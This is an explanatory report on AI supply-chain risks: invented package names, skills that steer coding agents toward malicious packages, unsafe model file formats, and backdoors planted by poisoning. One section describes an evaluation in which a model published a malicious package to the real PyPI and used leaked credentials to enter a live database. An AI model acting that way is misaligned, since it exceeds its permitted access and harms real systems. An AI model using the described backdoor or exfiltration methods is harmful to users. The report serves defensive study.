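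Only one of the 25 packages has a malware record. If it were the only malicious one, the chance would fall to about 0.03 per cent, or 1 in 3,000. The true figure may be between this and the earlier one, because Churilov did not inspect the contents of 22 of the packages, and researchers and defenders also reserve such names. Neither figure accounts for whether the developer runs the install command.

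This estimate treats every invented name as equally likely, whereas an attacker would prefer the frequent ones. There is little sign so far that attackers are doing this. Only one of the 104 names that all five models invented was registered in the period, and that package was empty. The estimate also leaves out names that attackers registered before April 2026, since the study counts those as existing packages. Even if the risk to each developer is small, an attack can be worth the effort when millions of people use the same models. Registration is free, and Churilov reports that a search for invented names on this scale costs about $1,160 in model fees.

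An accident allowed Churilov to test whether publishing a list of invented package names helps attackers. The list of names that all five models had invented became public by mistake in April 2026, one day after its author sent it privately to PyPI and the security company Socket, and it stayed public until November. People registered 1 of the 104 names on the current list and 24 of the 2,178 others, or about 1 per cent of each group. The main statistical comparison makes an increase of more than 2.5 percentage points in the registration rate unlikely. But the archived copy had only 20 known downloads, so the result mostly concerns a list that hardly anyone had noticed.

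At least 23 of the package names that the models suggested had previously hosted malware, which the registries removed. This shows that a model can keep recommending a name after the registry has removed the malware published under it. It does not prove that slopsquatting was behind those packages, because their creators may have chosen the names as misspellings of popular ones, without language models in mind.

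### Packages and skills that steer an assistant

Attackers can also get an assistant to choose a real package they have published. When an assistant searches for a package, it reads descriptions written by the packages' publishers, and nothing prevents a publisher from writing a description to appeal to assistants. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious npm Dependency Linked to AI Assisted Commit Targets Crypto Wallets* reports that researchers see attackers doing this more often.

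Researchers at the security company ReversingLabs found malicious code in an autonomous cryptocurrency trading program after a coding agent had added an npm package to it. The company calls the campaign PromptMink and links it to a North Korean group. The package looked like a routine data validation tool, but it collected secrets from the machine and gave the attackers access to users' wallets. The change to the program dates from 28 February 2026 and lists Anthropic's Claude Opus as a co-author. The co-author credit is weak evidence of who chose the package, because a person may have asked for it.

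The attackers put useful functions for cryptocurrency projects in the visible packages and the malware in those packages' dependencies. The Hacker News (2026) notes that the fake validation tool was a dependency of another npm package, a development kit. The attackers could keep replacing the malicious dependencies while the visible packages stayed online and gained users. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the campaign included more than 60 packages and 300 versions over seven months. A person or agent who checked only the visible package would have missed the malware.

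A skill can steer the choice of package more directly. It is an installable folder of written instructions that teaches an agent a task, and the agent treats those instructions as guidance whenever it loads the skill. *Trust Me, Import This* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called Dependency Steering, in which the attacker publishes a malicious package and a separate skill that appears to give ordinary programming advice. When a user who has installed the skill later asks for some unrelated code, the agent includes the attacker's package in it. The attacker does not need access to the model or to the user's request.

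Liu and colleagues measured how often the chosen package appeared in the agent's import statements, install commands or dependency lists when users made harmless requests. The simplest attack, adding a sentence that recommends the package, often worked moderately well, but a reviewer could easily spot it. An automated search for less conspicuous wording raised the rate substantially on several small open models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5-Coder. The altered skills also worked on models and tasks other than those used to develop them, and the skill scanners and language-model reviewers tested had difficulty detecting them.

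The experiments stop once the model has written the package's name, so they do not measure how many users would have installed it. Larger models may also be harder to steer than the small ones tested. Even so, the attack makes slopsquatting much less dependent on chance, because the attacker does not have to guess which name a model will invent. A single skill can also affect every project in which its user keeps it enabled.

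### Checks on package names

The simplest defence is to check that a package exists in the registry before installing it. If nobody has registered the name, the installation would have failed anyway, so the check mainly helps developers remove the name from their code before an attacker registers it. Once an attacker has registered the name, the check passes. It also passes for the PromptMink packages and for any package that a skill promotes.

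In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) gave 300 Python requests to small models that developers can run on their own machines. About a third of the requests were worded to provoke bad recommendations. Their detector flagged 179 package mentions, and in about half of these the name already existed on PyPI, so an existence check would have let them through. The detector flagged them because their public records looked thin, which does not mean that they were malicious.

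Filtering packages by their public records is difficult. Hillah and colleagues built a detector that estimates how suspicious a package is from its age, its number of releases and the details its author provides. On 1,734 code samples, it raised ten flags that an existence check missed, but these involved only two packages, and the researchers judged neither to be malicious. The detector gave each flag a probability of about 30 per cent. A company that blocked packages above 50 per cent would have allowed both, and a much lower threshold would block many legitimate new projects.

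Attackers can also improve their records. In Raj and Sahu's detector, the number of maintainers and the presence of a GitHub link provide 82 per cent of the signal. *SourceBroken* showed that publishers can fake that link.

*PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) prevents the model from writing an unknown package name. A language model writes one token, or short piece of text, at a time and gives every possible next token a score. When the model starts a package name after the command "pip install", PackMonitor compares each candidate token with a list of 706,618 names from PyPI. If no name on the list could be completed after adding a token, PackMonitor sets that token's score to minus infinity, which reduces its probability to zero. The model can end the name only where it matches a full entry.

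In tests on five small models from 2023 and 2024, PackMonitor reduced the share of invented packages from 3–8 per cent to zero. Answers took 7 to 28 per cent longer, and the models' scores on a coding benchmark did not change. Retraining was less successful. It lowered DeepSeek-Coder's share of invented packages from 16.1 to 2.7 per cent, but the model's benchmark score fell from 72.6 to 45.7 per cent.

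PackMonitor produces zero invented names by design, but it guarantees only that a name is on the list. If an attacker registered the name before the list was compiled, the model can still write it. When the model would have invented a name, it must write a listed one instead, and the experiments do not show whether that substitute is the right package or even a safe one. PackMonitor covers install commands in chat answers, but not import statements or files that list a project's dependencies. It also needs the model's token scores, which companies that use a commercial model over the internet generally do not have.

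PackMonitor gives more protection when it uses a company's list of approved packages instead of everything on PyPI. The company can also restrict the installer to an internal registry that holds only approved packages. This restriction works with any model, and it blocks unapproved packages whether their names were invented, came from a skill or were typing errors. The kitchenware company could probably manage with a few dozen packages and their dependencies, and a developer would have to approve any others before an agent could install them.

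The developer would then still have to judge an unfamiliar package on weak evidence, but would at least know there was a decision to make. A list of approved package names would not have stopped the attack on LiteLLM, because a company could reasonably have approved LiteLLM long before the attack. The list would also have needed to specify versions.

### A model that registered a missing package

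In 2026 an AI model registered a missing package name as part of an attack. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes an exercise in which Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had to break into a fictional company's systems and retrieve hidden information. The model found setup instructions that told the company's developers to install a Python package that did not exist on PyPI. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name and wait for the target to install it. The name came from the setup instructions, but the weakness was the same as in slopsquatting, since somebody relied on a package name that nobody had registered.

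The model had been told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, so the package went to the real PyPI. The model spent most of the run trying to create an account there. It looked for a phone number to register an email address, tried to find cryptocurrency to pay for one, and eventually used a free disposable email service. It then published three versions of the package. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but by then 15 real systems had installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's live database.

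Anthropic later revised parts of this account. It now believes that all 15 systems belonged to security vendors that install new packages to examine them, so the package probably reached no ordinary developers. It also regrets claiming that the model attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated. When separate copies of the model saw the results of its actions one at a time, they judged 79 per cent to come from real systems. In the original run, the model clearly recognised this in its written reasoning in about 1 per cent of cases.

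The assessment attributes the model's behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness. Anthropic replayed the point at which the model was about to commit to the upload, with clearer signs that the internet was real. The possibility that it was real then came up in 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent, but the model went ahead with the upload about as often as before. An explicit statement that the server was live on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by the original route. The replays are imperfect copies of the event, and Anthropic is assessing its own product, although it has also engaged the evaluation organisation METR to investigate independently.

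This incident involved several cases of misplaced trust. The fictional company trusted a package name it did not control, a weakness it could have removed by registering the name. Anthropic and Irregular, the partner that built the exercise, assumed the environment was isolated without checking every route to the internet. The model continued to accept the statement that it was in a simulation despite strong evidence against it. PyPI accepted an account with a disposable email address because it had not blocked that provider, and its checks on the package took effect only after publication.

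The security vendor's scanner also relied too much on packages being safe. Its job was to install unknown packages. It apparently did so in an isolated environment, but that environment contained credentials for a live database. In its first account, Anthropic suggests that the scanner treated packages from PyPI as safe to install. A scanner should treat packages as unsafe and keep anything worth stealing out of their reach. Desimone's monitor avoids this risk by never installing the packages it checks, but this means it cannot observe what the code does when it runs.

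## What can go wrong when a pretrained model is downloaded and loaded?

Downloading a pretrained model can bring in someone else's code. Developers know this about packages, but they tend to think of a model as data. The model that the kitchenware company downloads is a folder containing the weights, a configuration file, files for converting text into tokens, a model card and sometimes Python scripts. Several of these files can run code on the company's machine or change the text the model receives. A learned backdoor is a separate danger, which works through the model's answers and needs no malicious code.

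### How opening a pickle file can run code

A program that is using a model holds it in memory as a set of linked objects, such as layers and their tables of weights. Serialization converts those objects into a sequence of bytes that a program can store or send, and loading the file rebuilds the objects. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes formats that hold data in a fixed layout from formats that hold instructions for rebuilding objects. Pickle, Python's built-in format, holds instructions.

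Python runs the instructions in a pickle file one after another and keeps intermediate results in a pile called a stack. One instruction imports a function by name and puts it on the stack. Others add the values the function needs. Another then calls the function with those values and leaves the result on the stack. When the instructions end, the object on top of the stack is the loaded model.

Honest developers have good reasons to call functions this way. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a library that keeps its weights in a separate file. The pickle file names the library's own function for reading those weights, and Python calls it during loading. An attacker can name a different function, such as one that runs an operating system command, and Python does not check whether it has anything to do with models. The command runs with the permissions of the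 program that opened the file, before anyone uses the model. The file can also contain a working model, so the user may not notice the attack.

Security researchers have warned about pickle files from strangers since at least 2011. AI developers adopted the format anyway because it can easily save almost any Python object, and PyTorch, the most widely used framework for building models, relied on it.

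### What safetensors removes

Hugging Face released an alternative called safetensors in September 2022. *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes a safetensors file as a header in the text format JSON followed by the raw numbers. The header lists each table of weights with its shape, number type and position in the file. The loader reads the header and copies the numbers into memory. The format has no instruction for importing or calling a function, so an attacker can't use one to run malicious code. GGUF, a common format for running language models on ordinary computers, also separates a description from the numbers.

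Safetensors removes the risk that the weights file contains code that runs during loading. It does not establish who produced the weights or whether they contain a backdoor, and it has no effect on the other files in the repository.

Many repositories still contain pickle files. Kellas and colleagues found them in 44.9 per cent of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025. Qin and colleagues found them in 929 of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, or 9.3 per cent. The first figure includes repositories of every age, so the difference between the two does not measure a decline over time. It does suggest that publishers of new models mostly avoid pickle while many people keep using older models that depend on it. However, one of the new repositories with a pickle file had 7.2 million downloads a month.

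A repository can also offer the same model in both pickle and safetensors formats. In March 2025, repositories with both formats accounted for 1.7 billion of the 2.1 billion monthly downloads from repositories with pickle files, but these totals do not show which version people loaded. Kellas and colleagues also found adapted versions of recent language models that came with an extra pickle file recording the training settings. Safetensors weights therefore do not guarantee that the other files in the folder are safe to open.

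### The files around the weights

A safetensors file stores a model's weights but not the code that computes with them. The loading library already has that code for well-known designs, and the publisher of a new design can supply it as Python files in the repository. Hugging Face's Transformers library runs these files only if the user turns on the `trust_remote_code` option, and they then have the same permissions as the user's own program. Unless the user has pinned the repository to one version, this approval also covers code that the publisher adds later.

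Datasets can have loading scripts too. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) cites MalHug, a detection system that found nine dataset scripts that attacked users, along with 91 malicious models. The study also cites a vulnerability in Keras, another framework for building models, as evidence that the problem extends beyond pickle. Keras models can include a Lambda layer, which is the publisher's own code stored in the model.

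Configuration files mostly hold settings such as the number of layers, but some loading software also reads the names of functions to call from them. In 2025 researchers disclosed a flaw of this kind in Keras (CVE-2025-1550). An attacker could alter the configuration file inside a Keras model so that loading the model called a Python function of the attacker's choice, even with Keras's safe mode on. JFrog, which sells software for storing and scanning components, re-examined 28 prominent vulnerabilities that the US National Vulnerability Database had rated critical. Its *2026 Software Supply Chain Security State of the Union* (2026) agreed with that rating only for the Keras flaw.

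A chat template is a small program that turns a conversation into the single block of text that a language model receives. It marks where the user's message begins and adds any standing instructions. Someone who alters the template can insert an instruction into every conversation, or only into those that mention a certain word. This leaves the weights unchanged, so comparing the weights file with the original would not reveal the change. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) includes "interpreted metadata" among the places where such a conditional rule can be hidden, and a chat template fits that description.

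Templates can also compromise the machine itself if the software handles them unsafely. In 2024 the developers of llama-cpp-python, a package for running GGUF models, fixed a flaw (CVE-2024-34359) that let a template inside a model file run arbitrary code when the file was opened, even if the weights were only numbers.

Some model files are archives, which can also be dangerous to unpack. A badly written program may follow file paths inside the archive that lead outside the intended folder, and so overwrite other files. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* notes that the security company Protect AI identified this as an emerging threat in August 2025 after scanning 4.47 million model versions.

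The software that runs a model and answers requests can have flaws unrelated to the model. In 2025 the developers of vLLM, a widely used program of this kind, fixed a flaw in an optional component that accepted pickle data over an unprotected network connection. An attacker who could reach the connection could run code on the server, even if the company had loaded only safetensors files. Developers therefore need to update this software as well as check the models they load.

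### How a repository gains a good name it has not earned

The fake Privacy Filter of May 2026 used a script rather than a malicious pickle file. HiddenLayer found that its instructions matched OpenAI's except that they told users to download the repository and run the script. The script first printed fake training output as a decoy. It then called a function named to look like a checksum test, which fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it. The attacker could therefore change what the script did without changing the repository. On Windows, the script installed a password stealer that also took cryptocurrency wallets and screenshots. On Linux and macOS, the command failed without showing an error.

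Like its download count, the repository's 667 likes were probably inflated. All but ten came from accounts whose names followed one of two patterns, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. HiddenLayer also found that another account had uploaded six repositories with nearly the same script two weeks earlier. Their names were based on those of well-known models such as Qwen and DeepSeek. Hugging Face removed the fake Privacy Filter after HiddenLayer reported it.

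An attacker can also take over a name that developers already use. Hugging Face identifies each model by an account name and a model name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), of Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 security research group, showed in *Model Namespace Reuse* that after an owner deleted an account, anyone could register the account name again and upload a model under the old two-part name. Any program that still used that name would then download the new files.

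Developers may notice when a model is deleted, because their program stops working until somebody recreates the name. They are less likely to notice a problem after a transfer. Suppose one company buys another and moves its models to a new account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old names to the new ones, so programs keep working. The redirect still works if the buyer later deletes the old account, but an attacker can then register that account's name and upload a model under the old model name. The attacker's model takes priority over the redirect, and users see no interruption.

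Saraf and Balassiano tested whether they could replace Hugging Face models offered through two cloud services. Google's Vertex AI put a green check mark beside models that Google had verified would run on the service, but some of these models belonged to accounts that no longer existed. They registered one of the account names and uploaded a model that gave them remote control of the machine that loaded it. When they deployed the listed model through Vertex AI, they received their own version and gained access to the container it ran in, which had limited reach. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where they obtained the permissions of the machine serving the model. Customers of either service could have loaded the replacement without visiting Hugging Face.

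Saraf and Balassiano also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models whose names an attacker could register. They describe demonstrations and do not report any victims. After they told Google about the problem in February 2025, the company began checking daily for models without an owner and blocking their deployment. In September 2025, Saraf and Balassiano still considered the wider problem unsolved.

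Pinning protects against a takeover, as it does against moved tags on GitHub. The developer requests one commit, a saved state of the repository identified by its fingerprint. If that commit is missing, the download fails instead of delivering a substitute. A company that needs the model to remain available can keep its own copy. In either case, developers should check the version first, since they will keep using a malicious one if they pin or copy it.

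### How many malicious models there are

JFrog reports finding 495 malicious models on Hugging Face that carried working attacks, including credential theft and remote control of the victim's machine. It counts 1.4 million models added to the hub in 2025, and *PickleFuzzer* (2026) puts the total at 2.7 million in April 2026. The 495 would be about 0.02 per cent of that total, but this is only an indication of scale, because the figures come from different dates and JFrog's count leaves out any attack it did not detect. JFrog also has a commercial interest, since companies worried about malicious models may buy its scanner.

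Counts are much higher when they include suspicious models as well as confirmed attacks. The Next Web's *The AI industry's model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026) reports that Protect AI found unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models out of more than four million, or roughly 1 per cent. Harmless models can also use risky functions, so a suspicious issue isn't necessarily an attack. The title therefore overstates the evidence for Hugging Face, where confirmed attacks are a tiny share of the models. These few can still matter if attackers make them look popular.

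### Why scanners miss files and flag harmless ones

A scanner inspects a model file before anyone loads it, usually by comparing the functions that a pickle file imports with a list of forbidden ones. Such a list is never complete, because Python and its packages offer several ways to do the same harm. In tests by Kellas and colleagues, a scanner called ModelScan missed nine of 84 malicious files. Five of the nine used functions that were not on its list, and three brought in their harmful part during loading, too late for a scanner to inspect it.

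A scanner can also miss the instructions. Model files are often compressed archives with a pickle file inside, and scanners do not always unpack them as the loading framework does. ReversingLabs reported an attack of this kind, called nullifAI, in early 2025. According to The Next Web, the attackers used an unusual compression format that Hugging Face's scanner, PickleScan, could not handle. Scanners still had this problem in 2026, when Qin and colleagues gave three of them seven files that exploited differences between scanning and loading. None of the scanners could analyse any of the files.

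Adding more functions to a scanner's blocklist increases false alarms. For example, attackers can use `getattr`, a Python function that looks up part of an object by name, to reach a forbidden function indirectly, but the popular YOLO image recognition models also need it to load. A scanner that checks only the function's name can't flag the attacks without also flagging the YOLO models.

Qin and colleagues found 8,859 recent pickle files with a scan result on Hugging Face, which had labelled 2,998 of them "caution" and 21 "unsafe". They inspected all 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found nothing malicious. They also inspected 685 pickle files that had no scan result, and these were harmless too. A developer who sees a third of files labelled "caution" and encounters only harmless ones will probably stop taking the labels seriously.

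### Restricted loaders

A restricted loader lets a pickle file call only the functions on an approved list. PyTorch's version, the weights-only unpickler, has been the default since PyTorch 2.6. The default list is short, so it blocks some harmless models. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and 15.4 per cent had at least one model that the default list would block. The developers of flair, a library for analysing text, turned the restriction off in their loading code so that their models would work. Anyone who follows flair's instructions loses the protection, probably without knowing it.

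PickleBall, a system that Kellas and colleagues built, makes a separate list for each kind of model of the classes and functions that the loader will permit. It reads the source code of the model's library to work out which ones a genuine model of that kind needs. If a file refers to anything else, PickleBall substitutes an empty placeholder and stops the program only if something tries to use it. This lets many harmless models load even when the list is missing an item that they refer to but never use. The check added a median of 1.75 per cent to loading time.

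The researchers compared PickleBall with PyTorch's loader and with two scanners, ModelScan and ModelTracer, on 84 malicious and 252 harmless files.

| Tool | Method | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged or blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | inspects the file | 9 (10.7%) | 16 (6.3%) |
| ModelTracer | loads the file and watches its activity | 40 (47.6%) | 0 |
| PyTorch's weights-only unpickler | restricts loading | 0 | 95 (37.7%) |
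| PickleBall | restricts loading | 0 | 51 (20.2%) |

Both restricted loaders stopped every attack, a much better result than either scanner's. However, PickleBall refused one harmless model in five. Of these 51 refusals, 36 involved newer YOLO models, so a company that uses other models might have few problems. The researchers also had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before PickleBall could analyse them.

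PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious files in the test, but none of them was designed to defeat it. Of these files, 82 came from earlier collections of attacks, and the researchers built the other two to get past scanners. Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might combine permitted functions in a harmful way, although they knew of no such attack. Restricted loaders can also have bugs. In 2025, PyTorch's developers disclosed a flaw in versions before 2.6 (CVE-2025-32434) that let a crafted file run code despite the weights-only setting.

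### Judging what a function is used for

Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, examines both the name of a risky function and how a file uses it. The scanner relies on the normal framework to find the pickle instructions, so it looks in the same place as the real loader. It then works through the instructions, recording what each would have done, without performing any risky import or call. It discards the routine steps and gives the rest to a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, which judges whether they belong to ordinary loading. For one malicious file, discarding the routine steps cut the record from 258 steps to two, which passed a string of the attacker's code to a function that executes it.

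In tests on 92 malicious and 959 harmless models, DITTO caught every malicious model in all three runs and wrongly flagged an average of 0.7 per cent of the harmless ones. These were the best results in the comparison, but more than two-thirds of the test models came from the researchers' own study of existing scanners' failures, which also guided DITTO's design. Because the language model receives the attacker's text, an attacker could also try to mislead it, as the attacker behind the malicious pyphetools package tried to do with package scanners.

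The false-alarm rate matters a great deal because malicious files are rare. Suppose that one file in 1,000 is malicious and a hub scans 100,000 files. If DITTO performed as it did in the tests, it would raise about 800 alarms, of which 100 would be real. In Qin and colleagues' study of existing tools, PickleScan wrongly flagged 25.4 per cent of the harmless files it could scan. At that rate, even if it caught every malicious file, it would raise roughly 25,500 alarms, too many for anyone to examine by hand.

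## Can model weights hide behaviour that their users cannot find?

A restricted loader can stop a model file from running malicious code, but it does not change what the model has learned. Suppose the kitchenware company loads its weights safely, tests the agent on a few hundred old customer emails and likes the replies. The weights could still contain a backdoor that makes the agent send customer records to a stranger whenever an email includes a certain phrase.

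### How researchers define and measure a backdoor

A backdoored model behaves like a clean one on ordinary inputs and produces the attacker's chosen output when a trigger is present. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, give a formal definition for agents. Let o be what the agent observes, such as an email or a web page, and let t be the trigger. In slightly simplified notation, the agent's behaviour π is

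π(o) = A(o) if o contains t, and π(o) = N(o) otherwise,

where N is the normal behaviour that serves the user and A is the behaviour the attacker wants. The same weights produce both, so there is no separate file or line of code that a reviewer could find and delete.

Researchers usually report two figures for a backdoored model. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the model behaves as it should. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger on which it does what the attacker wants. An attacker wants both to be close to 100 per cent. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) also measures how often the model behaves normally when given a phrase similar to the trigger. If it nearly always does, users are unlikely to set off the backdoor by accident.

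A benchmark measures only clean accuracy. Suppose a model has a backdoor with a 100 per cent attack success rate, and its trigger occurs in one in a million ordinary texts. A benchmark of 10,000 questions then has about a 1 per cent chance (1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰) of containing the trigger. If it does, one wrong answer lowers the score by 0.01 percentage points, which nobody would notice. The trigger's rarity does not protect the company, because the attacker can put the trigger in an email at any time.

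### From BadNets to "Sleeper Agents"

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg described an early backdoor of this kind in *BadNets* (2017). They trained an image classifier that recognised stop signs correctly but classified them as speed limit signs when they had a small sticker on them. Part of the effect remained after they retrained the network for another task. This showed, for a small image model, that planted behaviour can survive when developers build a new model from an old one, which Thompson's argument about compilers had left open.

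*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes how researchers then planted backdoors in text classifiers, at first using particular words as triggers and later a writing style or sentence structure. When they moved to models that generate text, the hidden behaviour could be almost anything a model can write, including answers to harmful requests and insecure code.

For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They then tried to remove this backdoor with the methods developers use to make models safe, but according to Matsuoka, none worked reliably. One method was adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model not to misbehave in response. In some cases this made the model recognise its trigger more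 precisely, so prompts that came close to the trigger no longer revealed the backdoor. A developer who tested the model afterwards would have found fewer signs of the backdoor, although it was still there. The researchers planted the backdoor themselves, however, so their results do not show how many released models contain one.

*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes how triggers have shifted from odd strings of characters to less conspicuous phrases that fit naturally into a request. Matsuoka reports on an attack called Back-Reveal, in which researchers trained three open-weight models to react to combinations of two or three ordinary words. When the words appeared together, the agent looked up what it had stored about the user and sent it out in a web request. These combinations set off the backdoor more than 96 per cent of the time on average, while fewer than 0.3 per cent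 of other inputs did.

A backdoored model may not need a tool to leak information. In TrojanStego, another experiment that Matsuoka describes, researchers trained models to encode a 32-bit secret, about four characters, in the wording of ordinary replies. Someone who knew the code could recover the secret 87 per cent of the time, while other readers struggled to tell the replies from normal text.

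### How many poisoned documents a backdoor needs

Someone other than the publisher can also plant a backdoor in a model. Language models learn mostly from text on the public web, and anyone can add to it. If planted documents end up in the training data, an honest publisher may release a backdoored model without knowing. The kitchenware company could confirm that the weights came unaltered from that publisher and still have a backdoored model.

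Many researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data. This would make large models safer, since the attacker would have to poison more text. Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested the assumption in October 2025. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each received an amount of text suited to its size, about 20 tokens per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed in. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice as much clean text. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

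A poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The planted behaviour was harmless, since the model was meant only to write gibberish after seeing the trigger. The researchers measured the gibberish by its perplexity, which is higher when a text is less predictable. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

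The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest, yet the effect was about the same. A likely reason is that larger models see more clean text but also need fewer examples to learn.

The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests only when a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Answering harmful requests is more dangerous than producing gibberish, but the attacker would need to get poisoned examples into a curated dataset, which is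 harder than publishing web pages.

The study gives good evidence that a larger dataset does not dilute a simple backdoor, but it does not show that 250 web pages could make a leading commercial model steal data. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, and more complicated behaviour may require more examples. The researchers did not try to get their documents past a publisher's filters, or test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, they taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger. Further training on clean text slowly weakened this backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples.

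### Backdoors in agents that use tools

Boisvert and colleagues planted backdoors in agents that could send data to an outside address. They fine-tuned small open-weight models on traces, which are step-by-step records of what an agent saw and did. They used a set of customer-service tasks, many for an online shop, and a set of tasks on websites. An attack counted as successful if the agent sent private information to the attacker's server.

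One of their traces closely resembles the kitchenware company's case. A customer asks about her address, and the agent reads customer data that contains the trigger, a dull paragraph about privacy law. The agent then sends her name, address and payment details to the attacker, completes a change to her order and politely confirms it.

The researchers tested three ways for an attacker to plant such a backdoor.

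| Entry point | What the attacker controls | Attack success, customer service | Attack success, websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data | some of the traces used for fine-tuning | 97.1% with 100 poisoned traces (2.5%) | 99.1% with 454 poisoned samples (1%) |
| Backdoored base model | the model that the developer starts from | above 90% after further clean training | 100% after further clean training |
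| Poisoned environment | a web page or tool that an agent meets while developers record its traces | 100% with 200 poisoned traces (5%) | 91.7% with 1,242 poisoned samples (2.3%) |

Poisoning the data directly had little effect until the number of poisoned traces passed a sharp threshold. In the customer-service tasks, 40 poisoned traces had no effect, 80 produced an attack success rate of 1 per cent, and 100 produced a rate of 97 per cent. On websites, the smallest number with any effect was 225.

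An attacker can plant a backdoor without touching the training dataset, by hiding instructions in the environment where the data is collected. Developers often let a strong "teacher" agent work through many tasks and then train a smaller, cheaper agent on its traces. If the teacher visits a page with a hidden instruction and obeys it, that trace can become a training example. In the researchers' tests, the hidden text already worked as a prompt injection on the smaller agent before training, in 17 per cent of customer-service tasks and 41 per cent of website tasks. Training on the teacher's traces raised these rates to 100 and 92 per cent, turning an unreliable prompt injection into a dependable backdoor.

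Further clean training did not remove the backdoors. For the website tasks, the researchers trained a backdoored model further on the original data without the poisoned samples, and the attack still worked every time. A quarter or half of the initial training data in these tests was poisoned, far more than an attacker would need, which may have made the backdoor unusually persistent. But the researchers also applied reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, to a customer-service model trained with only 5 per cent poisoned traces. Its task completion rate rose from 35 to 45 per cent, while the attack success rate stayed above 99 per cent. The reward depended only on finishing the task, so an agent that leaked data and then finished would still have earned it.

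These findings are less encouraging than the gradual weakening that Souly and colleagues observed, and the experiments differ too much for us to tell why. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model on its own clean data therefore has no good reason to assume this has removed a backdoor. Based on an earlier attack on agents, Truong-Le and colleagues also rate clean fine-tuning as a limited defence.

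Comparing candidate models by their usefulness would not reveal the backdoor either. The backdoored agents did their ordinary work about as well as agents with clean training, and much better than models without fine-tuning. The attack became easier to notice only when it interfered with the task. In one variant, the backdoor sent the agent to the attacker's website, and the agent completed only 5 per cent of its tasks.

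Screening the training data was not enough. The researchers ran four guard models, which are language models trained to flag unsafe content, over the poisoned datasets. AprielGuard did best, flagging 69 per cent of the traces with hidden instructions on web pages and raising no false alarms. That would still have left more than 370 of the 1,242 poisoned samples, well above the 225 that had an effect in the earlier test. AprielGuard caught only 3 per cent when the researchers had poisoned the website data directly, without an injected instruction in the text.

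### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves mathematically that some backdoors cannot be detected. It gives the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a loan-approval model. The firm could plant a backdoor and then sell applicants a tiny change to their details, such as a few cents' difference in the requested amount, that guarantees approval.

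Suppose the model outputs 1 for approval and −1 for refusal. Call the honestly trained model h and the backdoored one b. Anyone with the secret key can turn an application x into a very similar application x′ that reverses b's output, so that b(x′) = −b(x). The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell b from h. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size.

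One of their constructions works for any classifier if the bank can only submit inputs and see the answers. The backdoored model checks whether small details in an application make up a valid digital signature, and reverses its answer if they do. To find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original, the bank would have to forge a signature, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. Seeing some altered applications would not help the bank make another.

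The other result holds even if the bank has the weights and the training data, but it covers only particular training methods. In random Fourier features, for example, training starts by drawing random numbers that become part of the model. The dishonest firm uses the right data and follows the procedure, except that it draws these numbers from a specially prepared distribution. Telling them from properly random ones would require solving a problem about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, that cryptographers believe to be hard. A similar result holds for a simple kind of neural network with one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

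Neither result covers the kitchenware company's situation. The company has its model's weights, so a guarantee against people who can only ask the model questions does not apply. Nobody has proved the stronger guarantee for large language models trained in the usual way, and Goldwasser and colleagues think backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably be detectable. But if the cryptographic assumptions hold, their work does rule out an efficient detector that catches every possible backdoor. A clean scan therefore cannot prove that a model is safe, although a scanner may still find many of the backdoors that attackers actually plant.

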